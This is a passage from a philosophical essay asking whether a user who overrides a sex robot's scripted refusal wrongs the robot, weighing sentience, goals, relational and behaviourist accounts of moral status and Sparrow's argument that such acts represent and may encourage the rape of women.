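*Why 'Meta-Rape' matters*, which deals with sexual violence in the metaverse, warns that the term "virtual rape" may make the harm seem less real or serious than harm offline. In that case, the word "virtual" risks belittling what happened to an actual person. But when the other party is a robot, dropping "simulated" from "simulated rape" doesn't do justice to anyone unless the robot is a victim.

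A defender of the violation claim can point out that people have applied the word "rape" too narrowly before. English courts held until 1991 that a husband could not, in general, be guilty of raping his wife. Abandoning that rule didn't weaken the word's meaning, because the wives had been victims all along. If robots were victims too, it would be wrong to withhold the word for fear of weakening it.

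So the objection can't show that the violation claim is false, but it does point to a risk in making the claim too easily. If the definition of rape also covered what the owner of a compliant robot does, all sex with robots would count as rape, and Damiano and Dumouchel could no longer use the word to say what is particularly bad about the rape option.

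## What kind of agent can be wronged?

A user can violate a robot only if something about the robot makes it a possible victim. Damiano and Dumouchel propose that the robot is a possible victim because it is an agent. They use "agent" in a thin sense, in which a car becomes an agent when it breaks down, because its driver then has to explain its behaviour by something about the car.

If being an agent in this sense were enough to have a moral claim on us, the driver would wrong her stalled car by kicking it. Once a mechanic had replaced the faulty fuel pump, she could kick the car without wronging it, because it would be a dependable mechanism again.

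### Two-way coordination

Damiano and Dumouchel's article offers a basis for a stricter criterion. They write that when we recognise an agent, we go from using it to interacting with it, and that in an interaction two parties must coordinate their actions before either can achieve its goal. They also report that roboticists distinguish between ascribing human traits to a doll or a car and inferring such traits from what a social robot does. So perhaps a user can violate only a partner that keeps adjusting to him as he adjusts to it. That excludes the car, which doesn't respond to shouting. It also excludes a robot that plays a recorded protest, but not one that tracks its user's mood and changes its replies accordingly.

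One problem is that coordination isn't necessary for someone to be wronged. A man who drags a stranger into an alley wrongs her terribly, even though he has had no exchange with her. Margaret Gilbert's theory of rights has a similar problem. In *Rights and Demands*, Gilbert (2025) treats my duty to you as equivalent to your standing to demand that I act, which she thinks comes from a joint commitment between us. Jonker (2020) points out in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* that, as Gilbert concedes, strangers then have no moral rights of this kind against us. Jonker wants to keep the ordinary view that if I burn down Stephanie's house, I wrong her "whether she is a stranger to me or not". Gilbert can accept the concession because she is analysing one special kind of right, but an account of rape can't, because it has to cover the rape of strangers.

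Damiano and Dumouchel could reply that coordination is only one way to become a possible victim, and that being human is another. Coordination would then have to be enough on its own, and it doesn't seem to be. A pilot and an autopilot may adjust to each other for hours, but the pilot doesn't violate the autopilot by overriding its correction. Suppose the manufacturer adds a voice that sounds worried when the pilot flies badly and relieved when he improves. The pilot might then feel uncomfortable about overriding the autopilot, but it is hard to see why he would owe it anything.

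Breaking off an exchange wrongs the other participant only if we owed them something, and we can't tell from the coordination itself whether we did. People can hang up on salesmen or leave dull parties early without wronging anyone. So even if the user of a rape option breaks off coordination by refusing to adjust to what the robot expresses, that alone doesn't show that the user wrongs the robot.

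### What it takes to wrong someone

A *directed duty* is a duty owed to someone. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) called it a "two-hat" concept because it attaches to two people, the one who owes the duty and the one who has a claim to it. What a person ought to do, all things considered, attaches only to that person.

In Jonker's example, someone who breaks a promise to help Stephanie move house does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. By contrast, it makes sense to say that we have a duty not to cut down a redwood for fun, but that we owe this duty to nobody. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, makes the same distinction between "a wronging" and "a wrong period". He says that the recipient of a promise, unlike a bystander, can release the promiser, insist that they keep the promise, claim an apology and forgive them.

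Jonker argues that some of these powers aren't essential. A person can't release others from the duty not to enslave her, yet an enslaver plainly wrongs his victim. A dead man can't release anyone from a promise made to him on his deathbed. Other people can also demand and blame, and it is good that they insist for the victim when she is too timid or unaware to stand up for herself. For Jonker, the victim's role in repairing the wrong sets her apart. The wrongdoer owes her an apology and redress, and she can forgive him in her own right.

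A robot's inability to complain, waive a duty or forgive doesn't by itself show that it can't be wronged. A baby can't do these things either. If a nurse handles a baby roughly, the baby's parents can complain and accept compensation on the baby's behalf, but the complaint they pass on is the baby's. Someone representing a robot would likewise need a complaint that belongs to the robot.

### Samantha's broken fingers

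In late 2017, men at a technology fair in Austria repeatedly mauled a sex robot called Samantha, leaving it filthy with two broken fingers. Its developer, Sergi Santos, said "she can endure a lot and will pull through", according to The Conversation. The case is a fair test of whether a robot can be wronged because the men's behaviour was bad on almost any view.

Software could make Samantha say that the men had hurt her, but a recorded complaint can't show that she had a claim against them. Jonker quotes a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim it as his own. To make the second kind of claim, a speaker must already be owed something. Waiver has the same requirement. If Samantha's owner can obtain a release by changing a setting, the release isn't hers, because he is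 only giving himself permission.

Somebody should pay for the fingers, but the money would go to Santos. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) similarly say in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that we may have a duty to treat a car well, but that we owe this duty to its owner. If Santos had broken the fingers himself, he would not have owed anyone redress.

An apology to Samantha would also make little sense. Jonker writes that a proper apology concerns the recipient's hurt feelings, disappointed expectations and violated interests. One of the men could say sorry to her, but he would have trouble saying what for. A technician could make her answer "I forgive you", but he could have made her say it before the fair opened, so the words would not show that she had accepted the apology.

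A guardian appointed to represent Samantha could ask visitors not to touch her, as a museum curator can for a statue. A baby's guardian can also describe what rough handling was like for the baby, or how it affected her prospects. Samantha's guardian could describe only the damage to a machine and the disgust of the people who saw it.

The Conversation's article argues that, going by human desire, the robot Samantha clearly "would not have wanted what she got", and it recommends starting from the kindness and empathy that people feel towards her. But both the desire and the empathy in this argument are human. The article gives a good reason to be disturbed by the men, but it doesn't show that the robot was wronged.

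A community could still adopt a rule that people must treat robots as though they owed the robots something. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, found that some writers favour moral consideration for robots because it would benefit human society, especially people's character. Such a rule wouldn't turn robots into victims because, on Darwall's distinction, a duty to treat someone *as though* we owed him something needn't be a duty we owe to him.

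### Sentience

Whether a robot could have a complaint of its own depends on what gives a being moral status. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, note that people's answers depend on whether they think robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant properties, or on how they think people relate to robots. On Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", imitation is enough, so a robot that behaves like a being with moral status should be treated as one. A robot that merely represents a woman may give people a reason to object to what a user does, but that reason concerns women rather than the robot. The remaining possible grounds for a robot's own complaint are feelings or goals it might really have, and its relations with people.

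The case for sentience is simple. When someone kicks a cat, things go badly for the cat from its own point of view. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say we owe it to the cat to treat it well because it has interests that matter. Although the cat can't speak or forgive, someone representing it would have a harm to report. A sentience criterion also gives the expected answer that Samantha wasn't wronged, since nothing suggests that she felt her fingers break.

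Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, object that we can't use this test on machines. We infer that animals feel because they are related to us and have similar nervous systems. They write that "the inference path collapses entirely" for artificial systems, because a machine could produce the same outputs with or without experience. Asking the machine is not much help. The philosopher Michael Scriven suggested in 1960 that we teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and then ask whether it has feelings (Harris 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*). But the maker of a sex robot has a commercial reason to build one that talks movingly about feelings whether or not it has any.

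This objection is serious, but it overstates the difficulty. Pasandi and Pasandi report that a team led by Patrick Butlin checked AI systems in 2023 for signs of consciousness drawn from the leading scientific theories. The team concluded that no existing system met the criteria, although some future ones plausibly could. Pasandi and Pasandi reply that these signs can't settle the question until we know which theory is correct. That is true of borderline cases, but a silicone doll with a moving head and a few recorded sentences isn't one. And a question can matter even if it is hard to answer, just as it matters whether anyone is inside a burning house when firefighters can't tell.

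Experts disagree about how soon the borderline cases will arrive. Schwitzgebel and Sebo cite several philosophers who think AI systems with moral status could arrive soon. They also cite Peter Godfrey-Smith and Anil Seth, who link consciousness to biology and hold that computational systems like today's could never be conscious. They add that even the best-known sceptics generally allow that an artificial system could be conscious if people built the right kind, which might have to be alive.

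### Goals without feeling

Suppose an illness leaves a woman unable to feel either pleasure or distress. She still has plans. She wants to finish her book, keep her flat and not have sex with her landlord. If he ignores her refusal, he wrongs her, and it would be grotesque for him to plead that she didn't mind. This suggests that desires might be enough for moral status even without sentience. (One can reply that the woman is still conscious, since she sees and thinks, and that her consciousness is what makes the example convincing.)

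Some philosophers accept the conclusion. According to Pasandi and Pasandi, Fabio Tollon separates being a moral patient from being sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo assume that agency and sentience together are enough for moral status, but they leave open whether agency alone would be. They define agency as the ability to act on desires and preferences, which is much more demanding than Damiano and Dumouchel's definition.

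However, it takes little for something to have goals of some kind. Harris quotes Daniel Dennett's 1971 argument that a physical system can be so complex and well organised that we need to treat it *as if* it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Dennett thought this was much easier to establish than that a machine can really think. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of winning, and an opponent who plays well frustrates that goal, but nobody thinks the opponent wrongs the program.

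So the goals must matter to the machine in some further way. Parisa Moosavi, whose 2024 argument Pasandi and Pasandi summarise, denies that machine learning brings AI any closer to having "a good of one's own". An older comparison may help explain what she means. In a 1974 article that Harris found, the philosopher Versenyi likened asking whether robots should have rights to asking whether cars should be serviced. A car needs oil in the sense that it won't run for long without it. But if it rusts in a field, that is a loss to its owner, and it is hard to see what the car has lost.

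Even if we infer a robot's goals from its design, those goals don't support the claim that the rape option wrongs it. A robot with this option is designed to act out a refusal while the user continues, so the user would fulfil its goal by continuing and frustrate it by stopping. The claim that the robot is violated requires it to have its own desire for the user to stop. Its scripted protest isn't evidence of that desire, because a machine built to act out this scene would protest whether or not it had the desire.

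### Status from relationships

Damiano and Dumouchel point to users who recognise the robot as an inter-actor and can form a relationship with it. They don't rely on the robot's feelings or argue that the user thwarts its desires. If this recognition and capacity for a relationship make the act a violation, the relationship itself must give the robot its moral status.

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend views of this kind. According to Pasandi and Pasandi, Gunkel argues that the search for morally relevant properties has failed and that relational accounts should replace it, while Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through social practices.

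This view is attractive because it fits how people come to care about one another. A man doesn't examine his newborn niece for signs of consciousness before he picks her up. She cries, she is family, and she already has a name and a place in the house. Any theory about her mind comes later, if at all. If we can't directly observe consciousness in a machine or a baby, it may be sensible to begin with how people live with the machine.

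Pasandi and Pasandi take this approach to current AI. They ask what obligations arise from people's relationships with these systems, without claiming that any of them is conscious, and they propose several levels of moral consideration. In support, they cite an experiment by Ali Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, in which four features increased people's moral consideration for an AI: having a body, helpful social behaviour, making its own decisions and expressing emotion. A designer could give a sex robot at least two of these features. But the experiment measured people's attitudes, so it doesn't establish whether an AI with these features deserves moral consideration.

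The harms that Pasandi and Pasandi describe are also harms to people. Users of the companion app Replika grieved when the company changed their companions' personalities. A family sued Character.ai in 2024 after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had used its chatbot for long periods. These are good reasons to regulate such relationships, and a regulator could act on all of them for the users' sake.

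A relationship can also rest on a mistake. Imagine a widow who writes every night for a year to an army captain she met online. They have pet names and a wedding date, but the captain doesn't exist. Several fraudsters take turns writing his messages. If she breaks off the engagement, she may feel guilty about him, but she hasn't wronged him.

People can also withdraw a relationship. If a village stops speaking to one of its members, he doesn't lose his claim to decent treatment. But on a simple relational view, the shunning would remove the status that lets him complain about it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a machine that has a human range of feeling and yearns to live, but its makers have put it in a bland box, and it can only display a prompt to confirm its deletion. Few people would form a relationship with the box, but a user who pressed "Y" would still wrong the machine.

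Relationists can reply that status depends on shared social practices rather than on what one person feels. Such practices change slowly, and a single user can't cancel them by losing interest. Relationists can add that basing status on properties is no safer. Slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved had the properties that mattered, and people have often done the same to animals. Somebody always has to decide who has the property, and those who decide usually have something to gain.

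The history is accurate, and it's a good reason to distrust anyone who profits from concluding that a being has no moral status. But the slaveholders were mistaken, and we can say so only if there was a fact they got wrong. If their society's practices had determined who had moral status, they would have made no mistake. A relationist can say that other practices, or better ones, condemn slavery. But the natural way to explain what makes them better is to point to what the enslaved people suffered and wanted, and that explanation relies on sentience and desire again.

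A relational view may not support the violation claim either. People build, sell, rent out and reset sex robots. If manufacturers sold the rape option widely, overriding the robot's refusals would be an ordinary part of how people treat sex robots, and that practice would hardly give the robot a claim that its user stop. Damiano and Dumouchel would have to appeal to a wider practice of treating social robots as partners. But the studies of AIBO and Robovie found that even people who call a robot their friend often give it little moral standing.

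### If the robot could feel

None of this shows that a sex robot could never be wronged. Mackenzie (2018), in *Sexbots*, imagines a woman called Jane who orders a sentient robot, Zlatan. They have what Jane considers a loving relationship until he decides to leave and travel the world as an artist. Jane then orders Stoner, whom the company has made so empathic that he won't leave. She bullies him, and he puts up with it because he attributes her cruelty to her own suffering.

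Mackenzie borrows Coeckelbergh's model, in which humans and robots are vulnerable to each other, but also stipulates that these robots are sentient and self-aware. That stipulation makes it easy to see Stoner as a victim. He wouldn't complain and would forgive Jane at once, but an outsider could still complain on his behalf because the bullying makes his life worse.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that building a robot to enjoy its servitude would not help. He says that designing a class of delighted servants would be ethically equivalent to creating a master race and a race of self-effacing slaves. On this view, the manufacturer would have done something seriously wrong before any customer used the robot.

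If sex robots were sentient, their settings would also be a poor guide to which of them were suffering. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company whose sentient digital assistants are miserable but express satisfaction because that makes them more useful. Similarly, a sentient "Wild Wendy" might hate the whole encounter, and a sentient "Frigid Farrah" might be enjoying it as a game.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose an *Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, under which designers should make artificial entities that prompt emotional reactions suited to their real capacities and moral status. A tool with a face that inspires deep empathy breaks this rule, and so does a sentient machine in a bland box. A present-day sex robot that pleads with its user to stop also seems to break it, because it invites a reaction that would suit only a being that minded what was being done to it.

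However, Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, provided that people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards. A man who treats the protest as theatre might qualify, so the policy doesn't clearly rule out the rape option. It more clearly rules out fixing the mismatch by giving the robot feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a *Grand Theft Auto* game released in 2050, with thousands of characters designed for players to mistreat. The characters feel nothing but act so realistically that players think they are suffering. It would be perverse to correct the players' mistake by making the characters able to suffer. Likewise, a company that made Farrah sentient so that her protests were sincere would be creating a victim.

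*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes we can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's partial answer is that the design should reflect the doubt. A system that probably has goals but probably doesn't feel should appear to have goals but not feelings. Schwitzgebel has also proposed that developers avoid building systems whose standing is radically unclear, and this suits sex robots better. A manufacturer would have to make either something that is plainly a doll or something that is plainly a sentient being, and it is hard to see how selling a sentient being for sex could be acceptable.

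The table shows whether a user could wrong each kind of object if the ground on the left were the only sufficient ground for moral status.

| Ground of moral status | A doll | A present sex robot | A hypothetical sentient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | No, because it feels nothing | Almost certainly not, because nothing suggests that it feels | Yes, even if it smiles or never objects |
| Goals or desires | No, because it has none | Probably not, because it has goals only in the way a chess program does, and the scene doesn't frustrate them | Yes, if the user overrides what it wants |
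| Social relation | Only if people generally treated dolls as partners with claims on them | Only if people generally treated such robots that way, which they don't at present | Only if people accepted it as such a partner, so a shunned robot would have no protection |

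## Does it matter that the robot does not react as a human would?

Damiano and Dumouchel anticipate the objection that a robot does not react to being violated "the same way a human does". They concede this but say that the act is still rape, and they don't explain why the difference is unimportant.

A critic might have any of four differences in mind: the robot doesn't suffer during the act, it has no lasting effects afterwards, its protest comes from a program, and it can't fight back or leave. Damiano and Dumouchel's best reply is that, for most of these differences, some human victims also lack the reaction in question.

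### A rape that nobody discovers

In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers Gardner and Shute imagine a man who has sex with a woman while she is unconscious from drink or drugs. He wears a condom and doesn't injure her, and she never learns what happened. He tells nobody, and a bus runs him over as he leaves the house. The bus would have hit him anyway, so the rape doesn't affect his prospects either. Gardner and Shute think an act harms someone only if it changes a person's life for the worse. By that standard this rape harms nobody, yet it is plainly rape and plainly wrong.

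Gardner and Shute call this the pure case of rape, and they think it reveals something about ordinary rapes too. If the wrong consisted entirely in how the victim feels afterwards, her feeling of violation would be irrational, because nothing wrong would have happened to her until she felt it. They find this implication insulting to victims. They conclude that the distress is a response to a wrong that has already happened, although it can make that wrong far worse.

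Freedman (2021), in *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape*, denies that the pure case is harmless. Gardner and Shute recognise as harms physical injuries and the victim's judgements about what happened to her, such as humiliation or a loss of trust. Freedman argues that trauma also includes the nervous system's automatic responses to a threat, which don't depend on any judgement. In her view, this kind of harm is the central harm of rape, and the wrong of rape consists in it. It is hard to say how far this applies to a deeply unconscious woman, but a body may well register things that the person never remembers. Statman, one of the philosophers Freedman discusses, objects that the pure case is an exception, not the paradigm.

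Neither side of this debate gives much support to the claim that the robot is wronged. On Freedman's view, it matters a great deal that a robot has no nervous system. Gardner and Shute think a victim needn't feel anything, but then the act must be wrong for another reason. Their reason, as Freedman summarises it, is that rape is the sheer use of a person, which treats her as if she had no value beyond her usefulness. (Gardner later put less emphasis on "sheer use", but still thought the wrong lay in objectification.) A man can do this only to a person, so if the robot is a thing, he doesn't degrade it by treating it as a thing.

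Gardner and Shute also hold that rape is a wrong against the victim, so the wrong must be based on some interest of hers. In the pure case, the woman doesn't react, but she still has her interests and her standing to complain. The comparison can't establish that the robot has such standing, because that is the point in dispute.

### What the victim carries away

People who are raped while unconscious often find out. In *Dead to the World*, Cressida Heyes argues that such a rape can make the restful anonymity of sleep impossible. She also argues that others can prolong the experience and close off the victim's future by playing the assault back to her, especially with modern communications technology. A victim may therefore have to live with what other people saw even if she remembers nothing.

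A robot's owner can delete any record of what he did from its memory, but the deletion can't be what makes his behaviour innocent. If a man gave his victim a drug that erased her memory of a rape, that would not undo what he had done, and most people would think worse of him for it.

Adding a memory wouldn't make the robot a victim either. Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe (2019), in *A Semblance of Aliveness*, expect that sex robots may collect data about their users and draw on it in later interactions. Such a robot could record that its owner ignored its protest and greet him coldly the next day. A car's crash recorder also records what the driver did, and the car is no worse off for having that record. The aftermath of an act matters because somebody has to live with it. The owner would have to put up with an unfriendly robot, but it is hard to see how the robot itself would be burdened.

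### Freezing, scripts and locked doors

Many people don't scream or struggle when someone rapes them, and some freeze. Freedman lists several myths that undermine victims' credibility, including the belief that there was no rape if the woman didn't fight back. She cites an Alberta judge who asked a woman in his courtroom why she couldn't just keep her knees together. She adds that the law in at least half a dozen countries still requires medical evidence of physical trauma.

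The judge and the critics of the violation claim use reactions to answer different questions. The judge treated the woman's reaction as evidence of whether she had consented, and didn't doubt that she was someone whose consent counted. The critics do doubt this about the robot, and take its lack of suffering as a reason for the doubt. A defender of the claim could say that they are repeating the judge's mistake, since they also expect a victim to react in the right way, but they aren't demanding that the robot prove it said no. Their reason may not be conclusive, because Schwitzgebel and Sebo's sentient machine in a bland box could suffer without showing it.

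Like the robot, a woman who is paralysed or tied to a bed can't leave. Her helplessness makes raping her worse because she would leave if she could.

Suppose a manufacturer gives a sex robot legs, and its owner locks the bedroom door. If the robot doesn't want to go anywhere, he isn't imprisoning it, just as he wouldn't be imprisoning a robotic vacuum cleaner by shutting it in the kitchen. The legs and the lock would make the scene more disturbing to watch, but we couldn't infer from them whether the robot wanted to get out.

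A human victim whose protest is scripted in the same way is harder to find. A frightened woman may repeat, word for word, a sentence she learned in a self-defence class. Somebody else wrote it, but it is her refusal because she uses it to make a man stop. The robot refuses because its owner chose that it would, so no one seems to be using the refusal against him.

### Why the objection is harder for affective coordination

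On many accounts of moral status, a reaction is only evidence of what matters morally. If sentience is what counts, a scream is evidence of pain, but the pain matters even without a scream. On this view, a being that reacts strangely, or not at all, can still be a victim, as long as there are other grounds for thinking that it feels.

Damiano and Dumouchel can't give this answer so easily. In their theory, emotions arise from an exchange of expressions, and they write that an individual's mental or bodily state never determines which moments are emotions. So if we take away the robot's expressions, we can't suppose that its distress continues without them. The robot becomes an inter-actor by contributing to the exchange, and its reactions are its contribution.

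In fairness, they concede only that the robot doesn't react as a human does. They think coordination with robots differs in kind from coordination between humans, so they can say the robot reacts in its own way. But it still has to react somehow, and though some sex robots might, others wouldn't.

### A robot that responds and a robot that plays a recording

Imagine that two men buy robots with a rape option from different companies.

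The first man's robot has microphones, a camera and pressure sensors. When he grips its wrist, it asks him to stop. If he grips harder, its voice rises and it turns its head away. If he lets go and speaks quietly, it calms down and looks at him. One night he shouts, and the robot pleads. The pleading excites him, so he shouts louder, and the robot pleads more desperately.

Under the theory, this is affective coordination because each party's expressions change what the other is ready to do next. The interaction can even involve an emotion in the theory's sense, since the user's aggression and the robot's pleading may settle into a stable point. This robot fits the violation claim about as well as any machine could.

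But the theory doesn't explain why the man's behaviour is a violation. He is becoming more and more involved with the robot, which is what an affective loop is meant to achieve, so the interaction is succeeding as coordination. Damiano and Dumouchel could answer that enemies coordinate too. A torturer and his prisoner may follow each other's expressions closely, and the prisoner is still a victim.

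That answer is right about the prisoner, but two friends who are play-fighting also follow each other's expressions closely, and neither wrongs the other. We tell the torture from the play by asking whether someone is in pain and wants it to stop, but the theory was supposed to let us call the robot a victim without asking that.

The second man's robot has only a speaker and a touch switch. Touching it starts a 30-second recording of a woman begging someone to stop. He can start the recording but can't change it. It plays the same way whether he grips the robot's wrist or brushes its hair, and it keeps playing if he leaves the room. It may shake him the first time, but by the tenth night he knows exactly when the sob comes.

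The theory's implications for this robot depend on the version. In 2018, Damiano and Dumouchel wrote that two kinds of robot can draw a user into an affective loop. One coordinates its expressions with the user's, while the other simply expresses emotions through realistic appearance and movement. The robot with the recording might barely qualify as the second kind, at least until its owner lost interest. In 2020, they made the mutual exchange of expressions central. A recording can't take part in that exchange, so on this version the robot's owner doesn't violate anybody.

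The 2020 version fits the theory better, but it has an awkward result. Both men want the same thing, hear similar words and do the same things to similar bodies, yet only one is a rapist, because his robot has more sensors. He could stop being a rapist by disconnecting the sensors and carrying on as before.

A man who drugs a woman so that she can't respond, and then has sex with her, makes what he does worse. But if a robot could be his victim only because it responds, he would spare it by making it unresponsive. Damiano and Dumouchel could reply that disabling a partner is itself a wrong, but that wouldn't cover a man who buys the robot with the recording to begin with, because that robot never responded to anyone.

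They could also accept that the robot with the recording only simulates a victim and condemn its use for other reasons. But their 2018 passage is about sex robots with a rape option in general.

### The body of a sex robot

Like Damiano and Dumouchel, van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe draw on embodied cognitive science, which explains thought and feeling through how a body engages with its surroundings, and on research into how infants coordinate with adults. But van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe conclude that people don't genuinely interact with sex robots.

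Part of van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe's argument is that the robot has *restricted expressivity*, meaning that it gives far fewer bodily signals than a human does. A human body expresses a lot, both deliberately, by reaching or turning away, and involuntarily, by blushing, shivering or crying. People notice very small differences in these signals. In research by Cristina Becchio and colleagues, observers could tell a cooperative reach from a competitive one before the movement was complete. Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe think such signals are especially important in sex, which is mostly wordless.

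The robot's smaller range of expressions might only make the interaction poorer, and Damiano and Dumouchel already concede that it is narrow and rigid. A more serious problem is that the robot's responses are scripted. When an adult and a baby play, they misread each other and recover, and the baby learns from these breakdowns. Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe quote the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy's view that dialogue "cannot be scripted and predetermined". They argue that if other people could never do anything unforeseen, dealing with them would be as predictable as using tools.

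This part of van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe's argument is somewhat dated, because a robot that runs on a large language model can say things that neither its owner nor its maker expected, and conversations with it do break down. But they mean more than unpredictability. They think a living being meets the world on its own terms because it has to keep itself alive.

Their simplest example is a cell, whose membrane separates it from its surroundings and lets in what it needs. Human skin is also such a boundary, with a social meaning as well, because touch both connects people and exposes them. They cite Jean Améry, a Holocaust survivor who wrote about being tortured: "The boundaries of my body are also the boundaries of myself." Developers of sex robots, by contrast, have to consider how well the artificial skin resists stains and heat, and how easy it is to clean. A user can scratch or tear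 it, but for the robot it doesn't mark being separate from the world or exposed to it.

This explains the difference between the robot and the woman in the pure case better than suffering does, since neither of them suffers. The man who rapes her crosses a boundary that her living body maintains even while she feels nothing. The robot has a surface, but there is no one inside to be exposed. Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe don't discuss the violation claim, and their point about boundaries couldn't settle it alone. It also matters whose boundary is crossed, since bacteria maintain boundaries too, and we don't violate bacteria when we wash them off our hands.

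They are mainly interested in how sex robots will affect their users, and they don't think the robot's limits are all bad. A partner with few expressions and nothing at risk might make sex more manageable for some autistic people who find other people's signals hard to read.

### Judging the robot by its behaviour

The robot's reactions matter much more under Danaher's ethical behaviourism, the view that we should treat a robot as having moral status if it consistently behaves as though it does. Feelings may be what ultimately matters, but we can't observe them directly in anyone. Our evidence that people and animals have them is their behaviour, and it seems unfair to require more evidence from a robot.

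Ethical behaviourism could give the violation claim a reason it lacks for thinking that someone is there. On Danaher's view, if a robot behaved like a woman in every way for many years, its owner should treat its refusal as he would treat a woman's. Damiano and Dumouchel, however, concede that the robot doesn't react as a human does. They dismiss the difference, but for an ethical behaviourist it counts against the robot's having moral status. A robot that failed the behavioural test might still have moral status on some other ground, but ethical behaviourism would then not support the violation claim.

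The robot doesn't have to resemble a human. Dogs don't react as humans do either. If a man hurts a dog, it may flinch the next time he comes in, keep away from him and protect the sore leg for days. Its reactions fit together. A sex robot may plead at night and chat happily at breakfast, and would have sounded delighted all along if its owner had chosen another personality. That isn't consistent behaviour of the kind the test requires. (The unconscious woman passes the test even though she isn't doing anything, because we know how she behaves when she is awake.)

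The main criticism of ethical behaviourism is that we have more than behaviour to go on. In her chapter of *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (Loh and Loh 2023), Imke von Maur attacks a similar idea about care robots, though she doesn't discuss Danaher. One of her examples is Alice, a small doll-like robot that researchers in Amsterdam introduced to three elderly women to relieve their loneliness. One of the women, Ms Remkes, told Alice that she would prefer a living human being. Alice replied, "Oh, that's a shame", thanked her for the conversation and said that it might see her soon.

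A person could have said the same words while feeling hurt, but Von Maur argues that nothing can hurt Alice. Caring about someone means that what happens to them matters to you, and she agrees with the philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn".

Another of her examples is a robot called NICA, whose developers describe how it would respond to Nicola, a lonely 73-year-old man. Nicola mutters "oh poor me". Without data from his face, the software classes his voice as negative and subdued and estimates a 0.74 probability that he is in a bad state. It then selects the emotion "sorry-for" and a plan to console him. The developers write that the robot is feeling sorry for him. Von Maur calls this plainly wrong, or at best careless, because the machine only recognises a pattern and produces an output, and it would make no difference to the machine whether that output was "I love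 you" or "I hate you".

It presumably makes no difference to a robot with a rape option whether it says "stop" or "don't stop." This is a better objection to the claim that the robot is wronged than that it doesn't react like a human. An octopus doesn't react like a human either, but people who keep one can tell that some things are bad for it.

Von Maur's argument also leaves room for victims who can't react. She acknowledges that a person in a coma or with severe dementia may be unable to care about anyone in return, but holds that others can still truly care about that person. She says that caring about people involves making their concerns your own. A nurse can take up the concerns of a patient in a coma, such as the patient's health and privacy, but it is much less clear what Alice's concerns would be.

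An ethical behaviourist will ask how von Maur knows that nothing matters to the robot. She assumes that robots aren't conscious, though she admits in a note that we can't strictly know whether they are, just as we can't with other people or animals. She thinks we have good reasons to believe that people and animals feel, and no such reasons to believe that machines do.

One reason to doubt that a robot has feelings is what we know about the causes of its behaviour. The developers of NICA can list the steps that lead from Nicola's voice to the robot's sympathetic response, and none of them requires the robot to feel sorry. When a dog whimpers, we have no comparable explanation that leaves out the pain. This argument is very strong for a robot that plays a recording, but weaker for one that runs on a large language model, because its developers can't list the steps in the same way.

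To pass Danaher's test, a robot would have to become afraid of its owner, avoid him for weeks and stay afraid whichever personality he chose. Few customers would want such a robot. A man who went on using one would have a much better reason than the owner of a recording to worry that he was hurting someone.

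## If the robot is not wronged, what could be wrong with the act?

A man whose robot plays a recording of a woman begging him to stop almost certainly isn't hurting anyone in the room, but most people will still think he is doing something wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots rape and representation* is the main attempt to explain what is wrong without treating the robot as a victim. He argues that the act represents the rape of a woman, may lead to more rapes and expresses disrespect for women, and that enjoying it shows a defect of character.

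The other claims depend on the claim about representation. If the scene with the robot had nothing to do with women, it could hardly insult them or encourage men to rape them.

### What the scene refers to

The owner may reject Sparrow's claim that the robot's protest can only refer to a woman. Some people are attracted to robots as robots, including robots shaped like women, and a man with this attraction could say that the critic, not he, is confusing machines with women.

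Sparrow accepts that these desires exist but denies that they settle what the act means. He argues that meaning is social, so one person can't change what an act represents by having something unusual in mind, just as he can't change what a word means that way. What an act represents depends on what other members of the community would conclude if they saw it or heard about it. As long as robot fetishists are a small minority, sex with a woman-shaped robot will represent sex with a woman.

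The community's conclusion could mean what most people actually think, or what a well-informed person would think who applied the community's own rules carefully. For a robot that shouts "stop", the answer is the same. For a robot that says nothing, it may not be. The careful observer would reason that sex without consent is rape, so the scene depicts rape. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain wouldn't see it that way, because they don't infer a lack of consent from silence when they look at depictions of sex. (He has no survey to support this.)

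Representing a rape isn't wrong in itself, since novels and courtroom reconstructions do it. Sparrow needs his other grounds to explain what is wrong with doing it with a robot.

### Does it lead to more rapes?

Sparrow thinks the argument from consequences is strong. A sexual fantasy connects the imagined act with pleasure, and he compares this to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs. Companies spend billions of dollars on advertising that connects their products with pleasure, so it presumably works. If it can sell Coca-Cola, he asks, why wouldn't a pleasurable simulation of rape make rape more attractive? The number of rapes would rise even if only some users became more dangerous.

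The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an advertisement for rape would have to overcome conscience and the fear of prison, not just the indifference that a Coca-Cola advertisement has to overcome. Such an advertisement might still affect a man who was already tempted.

Sparrow himself raises several objections to the claim that raping robots causes rape. Some people believe that the robots would reduce the number of rapes by giving potential rapists an outlet. The argument also seems to count against a great many films, books and games. Sparrow offers a counterexample to the reply that robots are especially dangerous because they are so realistic. Suppose the police practise shooting at humanoid robots, and a passer-by sneaks up and shoots one to find out what killing feels like. If raping robots causes rape, then "murdering" robots should cause murder. Realism might even help, since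 critics of violent video games often complain that cartoonish violence hides the effects of real violence.

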